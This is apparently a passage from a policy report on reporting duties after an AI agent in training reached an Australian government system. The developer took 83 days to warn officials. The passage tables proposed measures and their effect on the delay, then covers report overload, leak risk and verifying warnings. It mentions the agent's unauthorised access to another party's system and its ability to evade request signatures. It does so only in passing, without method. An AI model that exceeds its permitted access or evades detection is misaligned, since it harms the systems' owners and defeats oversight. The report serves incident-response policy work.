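The table estimates how the measures would have affected the 83 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, and the days Australian officials then took. The estimates assume that everything else stayed the same.

| Measure | Link it repairs | Effect on the delay |
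|---|---|---|
| Australian duty to report within 72 hours of detection | Reporting by the company | 26 days shorter |
| Copies of reports filed abroad | Reporting by the company | None directly, but could have prompted questions |
| Protected channel for employees | Reporting, around the company | Up to 29 days shorter |
| Signed agent requests, with an alarm on the portal | Detection by the victim | Up to 83 days shorter |
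| Preserved logs | Detection by the company | None, as OpenAI had kept its logs |
| Independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Detection of further incidents | Uncertain |
| Eight-criterion framework | Onward sharing | None unless a government already knew |
| US–China notices | Onward sharing | None; Australia would not be a party |
| Contact point staffed at all hours | Receipt of the warning | About a day and a half shorter |

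The largest figure in the table is the most speculative, because it depends on a signature the agent could not evade and an agency that was watching for it. A reporting deadline is far easier to legislate, and Australia already intends to legislate one.

### Overload, leaks and the unread inbox

A duty to report near misses during training could produce more reports than a regulator can read. OpenAI's log review covered several billion runs, and if only one run in ten million were a reportable near miss, every billion runs would produce 100 reports. Lawmakers could require immediate notice only when an agent has reached someone else's system, and accept a periodic summary of the rest. That would make urgent reports easier to notice, but a company that underestimated a near miss would report it only in the summary.

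Leaks are a further risk, since a thief could use a report on an unrepaired weakness to exploit it. If each of 20 recipients had an independent 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%. This is a good reason to send technical details only to the affected party and those helping it, and a general warning to everyone else, but a poor reason to leave out the affected party.

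Reporting deadlines already range from six hours for cyber incidents in India to 15 days in California. A company that meets the shortest deadline has met them all, so the deadlines do not strictly conflict, although companies complain that they do. The real problem is that engineers have to fill in several forms when they should be containing the incident. A common form would remove most of that work, but it would not help where one country demands information that another forbids the company to export.

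Finally, even a perfect duty to warn fails if nobody is watching the address that receives the warning. Information Age reports that Services Australia had analysts on duty around the clock, and the agency could have had them watch its public inbox without any new law. Recipients also need a way to tell a real warning from a fake one. OpenAI used AI to help write its email, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny relays, and criminals can use the same tools to imitate a developer's security team. If governments and developers exchanged contact details in advance, an official could call back and check. The IAEA regularly tests whether its members' nuclear contact points answer, and governments could run the same test with AI developers.
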